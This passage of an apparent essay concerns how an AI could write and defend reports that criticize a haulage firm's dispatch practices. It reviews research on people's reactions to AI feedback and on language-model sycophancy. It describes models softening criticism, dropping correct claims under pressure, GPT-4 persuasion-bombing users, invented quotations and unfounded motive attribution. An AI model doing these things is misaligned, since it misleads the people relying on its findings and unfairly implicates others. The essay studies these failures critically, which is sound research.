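Fey and colleagues based their advice on their teaching, and Ahmad and colleagues described one course. Like Buléon and colleagues, they didn't compare advocacy-inquiry with another way of making the same criticism, so their work can't show that it works better than the feedback sandwich.

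### What two of Argyris's cases can show

Argyris's evidence includes two meetings that went badly. In one, a three-hour session, a manager admitted that his way of asking questions had closed down discussion and that he should have refused an unreasonable deadline. His consulting team went on blaming others, even though the client had been largely satisfied and had given the team fairly high marks. Some team members had agreed beforehand that they could have done better.

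The case counts against the idea that lowering the threat is enough, but it can't show how often this happens or whether the meeting would have gone even worse if he had been harsh.

The second view alone doesn't account for the failure either. In Argyris's account, the manager asks whether the team made any mistakes but never names a specific one and gives the evidence for it. After hearing their boss agree for three hours that he was at fault, the team might reasonably think the matter was closed. Argyris wrote that the manager understood the trap but didn't know how to get out of it.

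The recording may have mattered too. The manager wanted a transcript so that people could settle later disagreements about what someone had said. To an ambitious young consultant, it was also a permanent record of anything he admitted in front of his manager. Someone who holds the third view would say the team was being careful, and we can't rule that out from the tape.

At London's Air Ambulance, by contrast, participants felt more able to share their mistakes when instructors described their own. But those instructors were talking about past cases, not the scenario under discussion, so their admissions didn't give participants someone else to blame. Their organization also already treated talking about errors as normal. An AI that opens with its own limitations, such as records it hasn't seen, invites the director to be equally frank but also gives her an excuse if she wants one.

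In the other case, about a dozen consultants had complained angrily about the dismissal of six colleagues, and the chief executive held two long meetings to hear them. Some thought the ratings were subjective. He agreed that they partly were, said the firm was trying to make them less so, and asked for ideas. Some suspected that the firm was short of money. He said it had more work than it could do and asked whether anyone knew otherwise. Others said that a company devoted to learning should have taught the six to do better. He answered that they had either been reluctant to take remedial assignments or had repeatedly failed at them.

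This is the first view in practice, with evidence, reasoning and repeated requests for rebuttal, though nobody offered one. The consultants demanded that management judge people on documented performance, but they gave no first-hand example of an unfair rating and only repeated their accusations. By Argyris's account, the dissatisfaction still eased.

Both parts of that story could be true if they involved different people. The angriest consultants may have done most of the talking, while others listened, noticed that the chief executive had answers and calmed down. A report that fails to convince the person it criticizes could still convince colleagues who read her reply. That would be a good reason to circulate the finding and the reply together.

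There are less flattering explanations. People may have felt better because someone senior had listened to them for hours, whatever he said. They may have got tired, or decided it was unwise to argue with a man who had just dismissed six people. Argyris would have seen the same quieter office in each case. He gives no measure of dissatisfaction before or after the meetings. He also credits the chief executive's training in the new way of reasoning, but has no comparison with an untrained chief executive facing the same complaints.

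Even on Argyris's reading, only people's feelings about the company improved. He doesn't report that the protesters accepted the reasons for the dismissals, or that anyone behaved differently at the next evaluation. The people being criticized didn't say at either meeting that the criticism was right.

### An experiment to decide between the first two views

A fair test would vary separately whether a report sets out its evidence and whether it is tactful. Researchers could recruit operations managers at many haulage companies and have an analyst compare each manager's dispatch records with a safety rule the company states. They would then randomly assign each manager one of four reports. The first gives only the verdict. The second gives the verdict tactfully, acknowledging the pressure of the work and blaming nobody. The third sets out the evidence and the inference and invites rebuttal.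 The fourth does the same tactfully, like the considerate report to the haulier. The same analyst would sign every report, and all managers could open their own records, whichever report they received.

Some of the findings should be wrong, because otherwise the study can't distinguish wording that helps people judge a finding from wording that makes them more likely to agree with it. For instance, the analyst could leave out the replacement drivers, so that a manager who checks the records will see the effect of late penalties disappear once they are included. The researchers would correct these reports after a week, before anyone changed a contract because of them.

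The invented figures below show why this matters.

| Report | Managers who accept a sound finding | Managers who accept a false finding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Verdict with tact | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Evidence, inference and invitation | 55% | 20% | 35 points |
| Evidence, inference and invitation, with tact | 70% | 25% | 45 points |

Tactful wording without evidence made managers 20 percentage points more likely to accept a finding, whether it was sound or false. Evidence helped them tell sound findings from false ones, and adding tact to the evidence helped a little more. A test using only sound findings would have favored the tactful verdict, which managers accepted 60% of the time, over plainly worded evidence, which they accepted 55% of the time.

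Argyris would expect evidence to widen the gap whether or not the report was tactful. On the second view, evidence alone should have little effect, because a manager who feels accused reads it only to find fault. The gap should therefore stay near 10 points in the third row and widen only in the last. If tact raised acceptance of sound and false findings equally in both pairs of reports, it would be working as persuasion, and an AI should use it sparingly.

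As soon as managers have read the report, the researchers should ask them how attacked they felt. A week later, they should ask whether the managers accept the finding and why. They should measure behaviour from the next quarter's log rather than from managers' own accounts, because managers who received a sound finding might report great changes at their depots while just as many lorries left on time after a warning as before.

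If wording affects acceptance by only 0.17 standard deviations, as self-affirmation does, the study would need about 540 managers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a change of the same size in the gap between acceptance of sound findings and acceptance of false ones, it would need about four times as many managers in total, or more than 4,300. A training course could supply people more cheaply, but Robinson and colleagues warn that written scenarios remove the emotions that make these conversations difficult, so the managers should at least read about their own decisions.

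The problems in the findings should also be easy to fix. If fixing one meant renegotiating every contract, the managers might do nothing after any of the four reports, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the wording had failed or the fix was too much work.

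## Do people take criticism differently from an AI?

In the experiment just described, the same analyst signs every report. But the haulier's director would know that an AI wrote hers, and that may change how she takes it.

A manager may take criticism better from an AI than from a colleague, because the AI isn't competing for her job and won't be at the next management meeting. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to expect people to listen more readily to a machine: they resist its pressure less, they worry less about looking bad in front of it, and they tend to think it neutral.

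She may also take criticism worse from an AI. The AI has no authority over her and knows only what is in the log, so she can easily dismiss what it says. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Shame or Anger?*, argue that people resent a machine's assessment because they can't see how it works, it ignores their circumstances and it gives them no chance to answer. The criticism may also feel like surveillance, since an AI that lists 200 dispatches has evidently been reading everything.

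In a field experiment that predates today's chatbots, Tong and colleagues (2021) found that AI feedback improved employees' performance, but telling employees that the feedback came from an AI made their performance worse. They called the second result the disclosure effect.

### The same verdict from a boss and from an AI

*The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 772 employees in China and the United States. In the first two, participants imagined receiving a monthly report that called their work late and full of errors and ranked them in the bottom 30% of their department. Some read that their supervisor had written it, and others that an AI system had. In the third, participants did a real task, listing ideas for a staff coffee area, and then received a similar made-up ranking.

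Liao and colleagues had 265 Chinese employees read about a fictional colleague who got a bad assessment, then rate how that colleague would feel. *Source matters, AI anxiety less so* (Marót, Palcsó and Szabó, 2026) gave 192 Hungarian employees the same mildly critical review from an imaginary supervisor and varied only how the supervisor had produced it.

| Experiment | Response | From a boss | From an AI |
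|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, China, imagined | Shame (1–5) | 3.59 | 3.34 |
| | Confidence in own ability (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.37 |
| Li and colleagues, United States, imagined | Shame (1–5) | 3.47 | 3.05 |
| | Confidence in own ability (1–5) | 3.45 | 2.63 |
| Li and colleagues, China, real task | Shame (1–5) | 3.04 | 2.67 |
| | Confidence in own ability (1–5) | 2.83 | 2.46 |
| Liao and colleagues | Shame (1–5) | 3.57 | 2.88 |
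| | Anger (1–5) | 2.05 | 2.25 |
| Marót and colleagues | Willingness to correct the mistake (1–7) | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| | Readiness to ask the supervisor for help (1–7) | 5.31 | 3.43 |

The prediction about shame held in all four experiments that measured it. The gap in shame between the two messengers was widest in the experiment by Liao and colleagues, at about 0.89 standard deviations, while the gap in anger there was about 0.27. (The paper reports 0.78 and 0.76 as effect sizes, but these are the standard deviations.) Participants expected little anger at either messenger, with both averages well below the middle of the scale.

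In experiments by Li and colleagues, participants lost more confidence when criticized by an AI than by a manager, contrary to the prediction that people would shrug off an AI. The researchers attributed this to a belief that AI is accurate and unbiased. In the third experiment, they tested part of this explanation by giving everyone a quiz about AI, then telling some, at random, that they had beaten 90% of other people and the rest that they had beaten only 10%. Among those who now thought they knew a lot about AI, confidence averaged 2.40 after criticism from the AI and 3.07 after criticism from the manager. Among the others, the averages were almost the same (2.52 and 2.61).

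The researchers had invented the ranking, so the supposed experts lost confidence because of a false report. A director who thinks highly of AI might likewise accept a false finding about late penalties without checking the tachograph records.

Li and colleagues also asked whether people would withdraw from their work, for example by thinking about staying away. Criticism from an AI caused less shame, which made withdrawal less likely, but it also lowered confidence, which made withdrawal more likely. The two effects were about the same size (−0.10 and 0.12 in the American experiment), so an organization that used an AI to criticize people in order to spare their feelings might gain little.

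Marót and colleagues found a gap in people's willingness to correct a mistake, which is the most worrying result for an AI that writes discrepancy reports. But in their AI version, a supervisor passed on AI-generated feedback without changing a word. Participants may have been reacting to a boss who hadn't bothered to write to them, and an AI that reports under its own name wouldn't insult the director in that way.

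All the human critics in these experiments were bosses, so the results don't show how an AI compares with a colleague from compliance. The criticism also came as a verdict, with no records to check and no way to reply. The experiments therefore compare an AI and a boss delivering what Argyris would call a Model I report. In a Model II report, the AI would show its reasoning, admit which circumstances it can't see and ask for a reply. These steps are meant to address most of the reasons Liao and colleagues give for anger at an AI. A Model II report might therefore cause less anger, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

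Criticism from a real AI can hurt. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) reports that novice counsellors who got AI feedback on most of their practice responses felt overwhelmed. "It feels like nothing's ever going to be right for this AI," one said. Another was upset that it kept repeating the same point. An AI that reads the haulier's log could find something to criticize every day, so it should group related departures from the company's stated values into one report.

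Professionals can also find an AI's criticism relevant without finding it helpful. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), 51 academic reviewers rated an AI's comments on their reviews on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. They gave the comments an average of 4.51 for relevance and 3.88 for being constructive. Fourteen of them agreed that some comments were inappropriate.

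### When the AI brings evidence

Two experiments on changing people's beliefs are closer to a Model II report in that the messenger gave evidence and people could answer back. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief of theirs that experts reject. A chatbot then argued against it with facts. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference.

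Boissin and colleagues concluded that the evidence was what persuaded people, as Argyris would have hoped. One weakness is that the label said "expert", not "human". In comments afterwards, 45% of the "expert" group clearly thought they had talked to a person, and 21% suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

Ballot and colleagues recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had them discuss a conspiracy theory about the pandemic with a chatbot. Some believed they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make the chatbot seem human. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when the chatbot was labelled as an AI and by nearly twice as much when it was presented as a human, although the researchers had expected the AI label to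 work better.

The AI label also made the conversation seem somewhat more threatening to face and considerably less neutral, which contradicts two of the three reasons for expecting an AI to do better. Perceived neutrality accounted for part of the gap in persuasion, but face threat didn't. However, the researchers had removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so the human-label group may have been unusually trusting.

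Ballot and colleagues suggest that the messenger matters more when a subject is personal, or that people had become warier of chatbots by the time of their study. If they are right about personal subjects, the messenger should matter a good deal to a director reading about her own depots. By contrast, a third study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that people who believed their debate opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than people who believed it was human. But being persuaded may have led them to decide that their opponent was an AI, perhaps because losing to a machine is less embarrassing.

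AI labels have had mixed effects on how people respond. The more consistent finding is that evidence persuaded people even when they knew an AI was presenting it. Accepting a discrepancy report is harder in one way than giving up a theory about a vaccine, because people have to admit that they broke their own rule.

### How strong a rebuke people accept from a machine

Researchers who build robots have a related problem, because a robot may have to refuse an unethical order and tell the person why. According to *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022), such a rebuke threatens both the person's desire for approval and their desire to act freely, which Brown and Levinson call positive and negative face.

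*Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) argues that the threat to face in a robot's refusal should be proportional to the severity of the violation. *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) starts from the premise that people expect a robot's response to be proportionate. By this principle, a rebuke can be too mild as well as too harsh. A robot that objects gently to something dangerous may leave bystanders thinking the danger hardly matters. The soft version of the haulier's report, with its phrase "some cases", has this fault.

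An AI that works from records has more trouble keeping its criticism proportionate than a robot that refuses an order. The robot has just heard the order, but the AI doesn't know how serious the departures were until somebody finds out who was driving. It can match its wording to what it has established by being firm about the number of departures and tentative about the reasons for them.

The robot studies also suggest a way to word urgent objections. In one scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot can obey, say that it is worried about safety, or say that it can't lift the crate safely but can fetch a dolly. Participants rate each response on measures including appropriateness, trust and empathy. An AI that notices a fatigue warning ten minutes before departure could, like the robot that offers the dolly,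 pair its objection with an alternative by telling the dispatcher which relief drivers are on duty.

None of this settles how much criticism a director will accept about a whole quarter's work, because refusing to lift a crate stops one action before it happens, and the supervisor can use the dolly instead.

### AI reports on teamwork in Zurich

In *Generative AI in simulation debriefings*, Tscholl, Ebensperger and colleagues (2026) had AI write reports on what people said at work. At the University Hospital Zurich, 41 anaesthesia nurses, other nurses and doctors took part in simulated emergencies. In one, a patient's airway collapsed after sedation, and in the other, the team had trouble securing the airway.

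The clinicians wore lapel microphones, and software transcribed their conversation as they worked. Two AI tools, Isaac and ChatGPT-4o, then sorted the transcript into ten categories of teamwork, such as mutual trust and structured communication, with a summary and quotations for each. This took less than two minutes and produced 26 reports on nine simulations. Four experienced debriefers commented on the reports without knowing which tool had written each one. All four had co-written the paper, so they weren't independent judges.

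The experts liked the verbatim quotations best. One thought the examples were well chosen but couldn't remember hearing them because the control room had been noisy. Another wanted the transcript to use in a debriefing.

Most of the experts' complaints concerned higher rungs of the ladder of inference, where the AI interpreted what people had said. One expert had noticed psychological safety during the simulation but couldn't find it in the quotations under that heading. Another had heard the team work through a standard step-by-step patient assessment, but the AI had chosen other remarks as examples of structured communication. The experts found some of the wording too assertive, and one asked of a conclusion, "how did the AI come up with that?" Another suspected that the AI had assumed which speaker was the doctor and which was the nurse.

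The AI sometimes credited the team with quotations that came from an instructor speaking over a loudspeaker. This is a serious fault in a report that criticizes people, because readers who see quotation marks will probably assume someone has checked who was speaking. The experts asked for speakers' names, and for timestamps so they could find the moment on video.

They also missed things that the transcript couldn't contain, such as the calm tone that had helped people feel safe. One wanted the AI to point out what nobody had said, such as when a team member failed to confirm an instruction. Discrepancies are often omissions like this. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably sort the remarks better, but it still couldn't recover tone of voice from a transcript.

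At the end of each training day, the researchers asked participants how they felt about having an AI observe them, and analysed 27 interviews. Some forgot it was there. One felt tense at being watched, whether by an AI or a person. Several called AI objective or fair, though one added that it looks only at what people give it, which can also be a disadvantage. Another said that people show when they are unsure, whereas a computer seems confident even when it is wrong. Participants wanted a human to interpret the results and lead the discussion.

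None of the participants in the Zurich interviews ever saw a report. Tscholl and colleagues write that participants didn't perceive the AI as threatening, but it hadn't yet told them anything about themselves. The consultants in Argyris's study had also liked their firm's evaluation system until the first unsatisfactory rating arrived. The Zurich interviews are evidence about how people feel when an AI records them, but they can't show how people would take its criticism.

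People may still change what they record when they know an AI will assess it. In an experiment reported in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, people who thought an AI was assessing them presented themselves as about 0.3 standard deviations more analytical than people who expected a human assessor. Dispatchers who know that an AI reads the log might similarly start adding "driver checked" to every entry, which would make the log look better but less useful for finding out whether drivers were tired.

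### What the reviews of AI in debriefing conclude

*Artificial intelligence to support debriefing in simulation-based healthcare education* (Alnazawi and Almarhabi, 2026) found only seven studies on the subject, including the one from Zurich. It concludes that AI currently supports human debriefers and doesn't replace them. But this mostly describes how the researchers in those studies chose to use AI. Few of the studies let an AI lead, so they can't show that a human leads better. One that did, a pilot with 52 nursing students, found no significant link between time spent in an AI-led debriefing and grades. Most of the others measured whether a tool worked and whether people found it useful.

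Stocks, Place and colleagues (2026), in *AI integration in healthcare simulation debriefing*, also want people to keep authority over what an AI's output means. One reason is that chatbots that debrief learners directly can be too positive, which matters a great deal for discrepancy reports. They also ask whether educators, many of whom enjoy these conversations, would want to hand debriefing over even if an AI did it faster and better. That is a fair question, but it concerns what is good for debriefers, and the people they debrief might answer it differently.

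### Who should deliver the finding

The company can let the AI deliver its own report, have a person present the finding using the AI's evidence, or combine the two. Marót and colleagues tested something like the combination in one version of their review, where the supervisor wrote the feedback and used AI to refine it. Responses to this version didn't differ significantly from those to purely human feedback, and people were more willing to correct their mistake than when the feedback came unaltered from an AI (5.56 against 4.43).

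In another version, the AI wrote the feedback and the supervisor reviewed and approved it. Compared with the unaltered AI version, this improved only how people felt towards the supervisor, including their readiness to ask for help. The two mixed versions didn't differ significantly, but with about fifty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The results give some reason to think a person should do more than review and approve what an AI has written.

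At the haulier, Ms Shaw in compliance could pick twenty dispatches from the AI's list and ring the depots to ask who drove. She might discover the replacement drivers before the director saw the finding. She could also hear a dispatcher hesitate, which the AI can't do from a log. Then she could write down what she thinks happened and discuss it with the director, who could argue with her about it.

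Ms Shaw may soften the AI's findings, because she has a career at the company to protect. In the study of New Zealand school leaders, people kept more than half of their important beliefs about a problem to themselves. The AI's counts, dispatch list and statement of what would prove it wrong should therefore accompany her note unaltered and go to everyone who was due to receive them. If she disagrees with the AI, she can explain why in the note.

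Ms Shaw should also say who did what. Leaving the AI out might not avoid people's reaction to the label, since *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes research in which merely suspecting that an AI had been involved made a message seem less supportive. Hiding the AI's part would also fail the test for gimmicks, because the wording would stop working once the director learned why she had put only her own name on it. One sentence is enough: "An AI counted the dispatches, I checked twenty of them with the depots, and the conclusion is mine."

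This arrangement works only if Ms Shaw had no part in the practice being criticized. If compliance had approved the penalty clauses, she would be presenting a finding about her own work, and the company would need somebody else to present it. The company should choose that person before the AI starts reading the log, because afterwards everyone will know whom the finding embarrasses.

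## Can AI systems write such reports and stand by them?

Whoever presents the finding, the AI still has to draft it and respond to the replies. People tend to do both badly, and language models learn to write from human text.

Rogers and Teehankee (2025) argue in *Misaligned from Within* that models have probably absorbed Model I from their training text and will reproduce it. In their one case study, a model acts as a human-resources consultant. Its advice sounds professional, but they judge that it keeps reinforcing unproductive problem-solving and blocks deeper learning. They fear that companies that build such models into their decisions will entrench their own defensive habits and give those habits the AI's authority.

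Advice like that could easily be mistaken for good management. Suppose the haulier's director asks a model how to handle dispatchers who overlook fatigue warnings. It suggests meeting each of them privately, opening with something positive and agreeing on a plan for improvement. The model has accepted her view that the dispatchers are at fault and hasn't suggested asking them what happened.

One case shows that a model can give defensive advice, but not how often models do so or whether a human consultant would have done better. Rogers and Teehankee also judged the advice themselves, using the theory they were defending. The cause is uncertain too. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traces models' agreeableness partly to later training on people's preferences between answers. If that is the main cause, developers could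 reduce the problem by changing what they reward, without having to find text written by people who practise Model II.

Fortune (2026) also reported on research led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, in which models asked about a workplace problem tended to favour fashionable buzzwords over the advice that best fitted the case. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes a game in which players write emails as a human-resources officer, and compares more than 600 emails by people and models. The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's varied more. AI judges consistently preferred the models' emails. If the haulier had a second AI check the wording of a draft, that AI might well choose the soft version.

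### Softening criticism and backing down

Researchers call it social sycophancy when a model is too protective of a user's self-image. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) lists five behaviours from earlier work: affirming the user's feelings, endorsing whichever side of a moral conflict the user presents, hedging, avoiding direct recommendations and accepting the user's assumptions. The soft version of the haulier's report has at least three of them, since it sympathizes, hedges and recommends nothing definite.

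Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models for social sycophancy, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave each model 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. An AI judge checked whether the model affirmed the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's account. They also used 1,000 conflicts told from both sides to count how often a model told both people they were not in the wrong.

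They ran everything through both the ordinary chat website and the API, which companies use to build a model into their own software. The table gives the share of sycophantic responses across all four measures combined.

| Model | Chat website | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

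Claude softened its criticism 31 percentage points more often on the website than through the API. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on one measure, clearing both people in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but 43.0% on the website. A company therefore can't assume that a model that is frank in a developer's test will be equally frank when a director uses it in the chat window.

These rates probably overstate the problem. Softened criticism can be good manners, as Klem and Peters acknowledge, and the forum's verdicts are only one community's opinion. In the two-sided test, models could answer only that the writer was or wasn't in the wrong, so a model that would have blamed nobody also counted as sycophantic. Even so, the haulier could easily adapt the test by giving the AI the same log twice, once with a request from the director and once with a request from a driver, and checking whether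 it reports the same finding.

A model also has to stand by a finding when somebody disputes it. Alnasser and colleagues asked 14 models for facts, explanations and advice, then challenged the answers with remarks such as "That's baseless." The models kept their original claim in 65% of 32,340 replies, softened it in 18% and dropped it in 15%. The share of claims dropped ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. The study didn't score whether the original claims were right, so the models may have been justified in softening or dropping some of them.

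The models also apologized to, praised or agreed with the user in 85% of replies. They apologized explicitly in a third of replies, and in 59% of those they left their claim unchanged. A director who reads "I apologize for the confusion" could reasonably think the AI has withdrawn the finding. The AI should apologize for a mistake it has identified, and otherwise say plainly that the finding stands.

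*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in longer conversations. A simulated user sent five messages, adapting to the model's answers and pressing for a preferred conclusion. An AI judge then scored whether the model had flattered the user, given in without a reason or let the user's wishes distort its assessment. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 64.4% of conversations, GPT-6-Astra in 27.4% and Grok 4.6 in 26.2%. Five of the eight models failed in roughly half of their conversations or more.

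Pulipaka and colleagues deliberately chose difficult conversations. They drafted each scenario twice and, if another model failed on only one of the drafts, kept that one. They also counted faults that deleting a single clause would fix, and only about a third of the failures were worse than that. But 94% of the faults the judge cited came after the model's first reply. A company that checks only the AI's first report, and not the correspondence that follows, would miss most failures of this kind.

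An AI that reads a haulier's files works as an agent, using tools over several steps. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models in such setups reversed 13% to 27.5% of correct judgments, depending on the model, when a user asserted something false. Just asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. The models included o3, which is now old.

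Newer models are improving. In its alignment assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. An AI writing a discrepancy report could make the same mistake by lecturing the director about road deaths.

### Two replies to the haulier report

The Model II report invites rebuttal, so the AI has to yield to evidence but not to displeasure. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) defines these as separate abilities. Let π(· | P, C, Q) stand for the probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers to a question Q, when it has the records C and is under pressure P, such as an assertion of authority. The model is pressure-independent if

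π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | no pressure, C, Q)

at every strength of pressure. It is evidence-responsive if those probabilities change when different records, C′, replace C. A model that never changed any answer would be perfectly pressure-independent, and no use to the director.

Suppose she answers the Model II report with one line, saying that dispatchers swap tired drivers when they can, and attaches the tachograph records for all 200 trips. The AI matches the driver on each trip with the driver who triggered the warning. It finds the pattern of replacements that, by the report's own test, refutes the claim about penalties. A good response would be:

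> You were right about the penalties, and I have withdrawn that claim. According to the records, a replacement drove 39 of the 114 lorries that left on time with a penalty at stake, and none of the 50 that left on time without one. The driver who triggered the warning therefore left on time in 75 of 120 cases with a penalty and 50 of 80 without, which is 62.5% in both groups. My other claim now rests on 125 departures instead of 164, because only in those did the driver who triggered the warning still leave on schedule. I think that conflicts with "safety before schedule", unless someone checked that the driver was fit to go. Does dispatch record such checks? Ms Shaw will send this correction to everyone who received the first note.

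The AI could concede too much to her. If it withdrew the whole note, it would be evidence-responsive by the definition above, because its answer would have changed, but it would have dropped the 125 departures without explanation.

The AI could also refuse to give up its claim about penalties. Dispatchers found replacements only when lateness cost money, and the AI could present this as new proof that they put money first. That may be worth asking about, but only after the AI has withdrawn the claim.

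Some models also discount evidence because of who supplies it. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small open models a reference note that contradicted a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B corrected 53.7% of its wrong answers when the note came as a neutral document, but 40.0% when the user presented the same note as their own opinion. The other three models showed the same pattern. Some caution about an interested party's summary is sensible, but the AI can check the tachograph files itself, and after that it shouldn't matter that the director sent them.

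Now suppose she sends no records. She writes that she has run the operation for 19 years, that the note insults her staff, that they would never send out a tired driver, and that she wants it withdrawn today. The AI should answer:

> I can see why the note is unwelcome. I have checked the counts again and found no error. You didn't say who drove on these trips or whether anyone checked them, so I have not changed either claim. You say your staff would never send out a tired driver. If they have a way of making sure, could you tell me how it works, or ask a dispatcher to describe what happened on a few of the trips? That could change my conclusion. I can't mark the note as withdrawn while I think it is right, so I have passed your request to Ms Shaw, who will take replies until 30 April.

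In this response, the AI acknowledges the director's anger in one sentence but doesn't let it influence the finding. Her 19 years are a good reason to expect that she knows something useful, so the AI asks for it, but they don't show who was driving in February. The AI also picks out the one testable statement in her message. It doesn't apologize for the finding or send her another page of statistics.

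Real replies often mix pressure with new information, for instance if the director attaches the records and angrily demands that the AI withdraw everything. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tests models with each separately and with both at once. In the combined version, the answer shows which one influenced the model more. In the director's case, it would be stubborn to keep both claims and sycophantic to withdraw both, so the AI should withdraw the claim about penalties and keep the one about the warnings, as it would if she had been polite.

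### Claiming more than the records show

A model can also state its conclusions with too much confidence. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes an experiment in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4, a model several generations old, to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, it produced more statistics to support it. When they pressed further, it apologized, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept its conclusion. It then used a wider range of rhetoric.

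GPT-4's responses were both polite and stubborn, a combination that a simple test for sycophancy could miss. They also fit Model I, in which people try to win while seeming rational. A director who argued with such a model might stop objecting because she was exhausted, and the AI would then record that she had raised no further objections.

The way a question is worded can also make an AI overconfident. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that models may stop being careful about causes when users want practical help, such as advice on how to act on a result or explain it at a management meeting. If the director asks what the log shows, the AI has good reason to mention that the log doesn't record who drove. But if she asks how to stop dispatchers from chasing penalties, her question already assumes an explanation, and a helpful model may answer without challenging it.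 The company should therefore ask for the finding first, and for recommendations only after the replies have arrived.

A model may attribute motives for the same reason. In the example that Pulipaka and colleagues use to explain their scoring, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline deliberately and asks for help with a complaint. The model should say that a missed deadline doesn't establish intent, and weigh any records showing that the colleague was overloaded. With an ordinary prompt, the models they tested failed to weigh evidence fairly in 18% of the sycophancy conversations and gave out-of-proportion praise or blame in 16%. So sycophancy towards one person can produce an unfair accusation against another. If the director already distrusts the night dispatcher, a sycophantic AI may attribute a motive to him that the log doesn't support.

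Quotations need a separate check, because a model can write a convincing message that nobody sent. Software can search the records for every quotation in a draft and reject any that don't match word for word. That would catch invented messages but not wrongly attributed ones, like the instructor's remarks that the AI in Zurich credited to the team. The search should therefore also return the speaker, the time and the messages before and after. Overconfident wording, which the Zurich experts also noticed, is harder to catch automatically. A person can check for it by asking whether each sentence describes a log entry or explains it.

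### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both revise them. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, Claude may choose what to emphasize and may put things kindly, but it shouldn't mislead or tell even white lies, and it should generally avoid being deliberately vague. The soft version of the haulier's report would break the rule about vagueness, but the considerate version would probably comply.

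The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec take much the same position. They tell models not to flatter users or change their stance just to agree with them. By default, the Model Spec also treats deliberately withholding information as misleading if the information would materially change the user's understanding, and the soft version's omissions would surely count.

Both documents also call for a model to raise concerns with the people it works for. The Model Spec says a model should point out when a user's plan seems to conflict with the user's own goals, and then generally respect the user's decision. The constitution says Claude can raise a concern in the conversation, propose an alternative, ask for further authorization, or decline to take part.

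If people with authority reject the concern, neither company wants the model to take it elsewhere on its own initiative. The Model Spec says that models shouldn't take it upon themselves to enforce laws or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. The constitution tells Claude to more or less rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now, because Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough and mistakes could do great harm. It also forbids sabotage and deception as ways of disagreeing. But it lets Claude use a reporting channel that someone with the authority to do so has set up for that kind of concern.

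Under these rules, the haulier's AI could refuse to write that there were no problems with fatigue warnings in the first quarter, but it could not send the dispatch list to the road-safety regulator. It may send the director's demand to Ms Shaw only if the company has said it may, and the company should give that permission in writing before the AI opens the log. Without it, an AI that followed the rules carefully might have nobody to tell about the demand except the director who made it.

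A company can also influence how readily its AI raises concerns. Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts*, describe three kinds of assistant: a supportive one that reinforces the company's mission, an adversarial one that stress-tests it, and a diverse one that brings in other stakeholders' views. They warn that a supportive assistant may reinforce leaders' flawed goals instead of questioning them. At the haulier, even a supportive assistant ought to report the discrepancy, since "safety before schedule" is part of the declared mission. But if the company tunes the assistant on how managers actually decide, it may learn the theory-in-use and fail to flag the discrepancy in the log.

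### Prompting and training towards Model II

Some researchers want AI to help people question their assumptions. In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Sarkar (2024) discusses Argyris's double-loop learning, then proposes a more confrontational approach, an AI "provocateur" that criticizes a user's work instead of doing it. Sarkar admits that constant criticism would frustrate people and that no benchmark existed for such an AI. Rogers and Teehankee end by exploring whether developers could build models that help people learn Model II.

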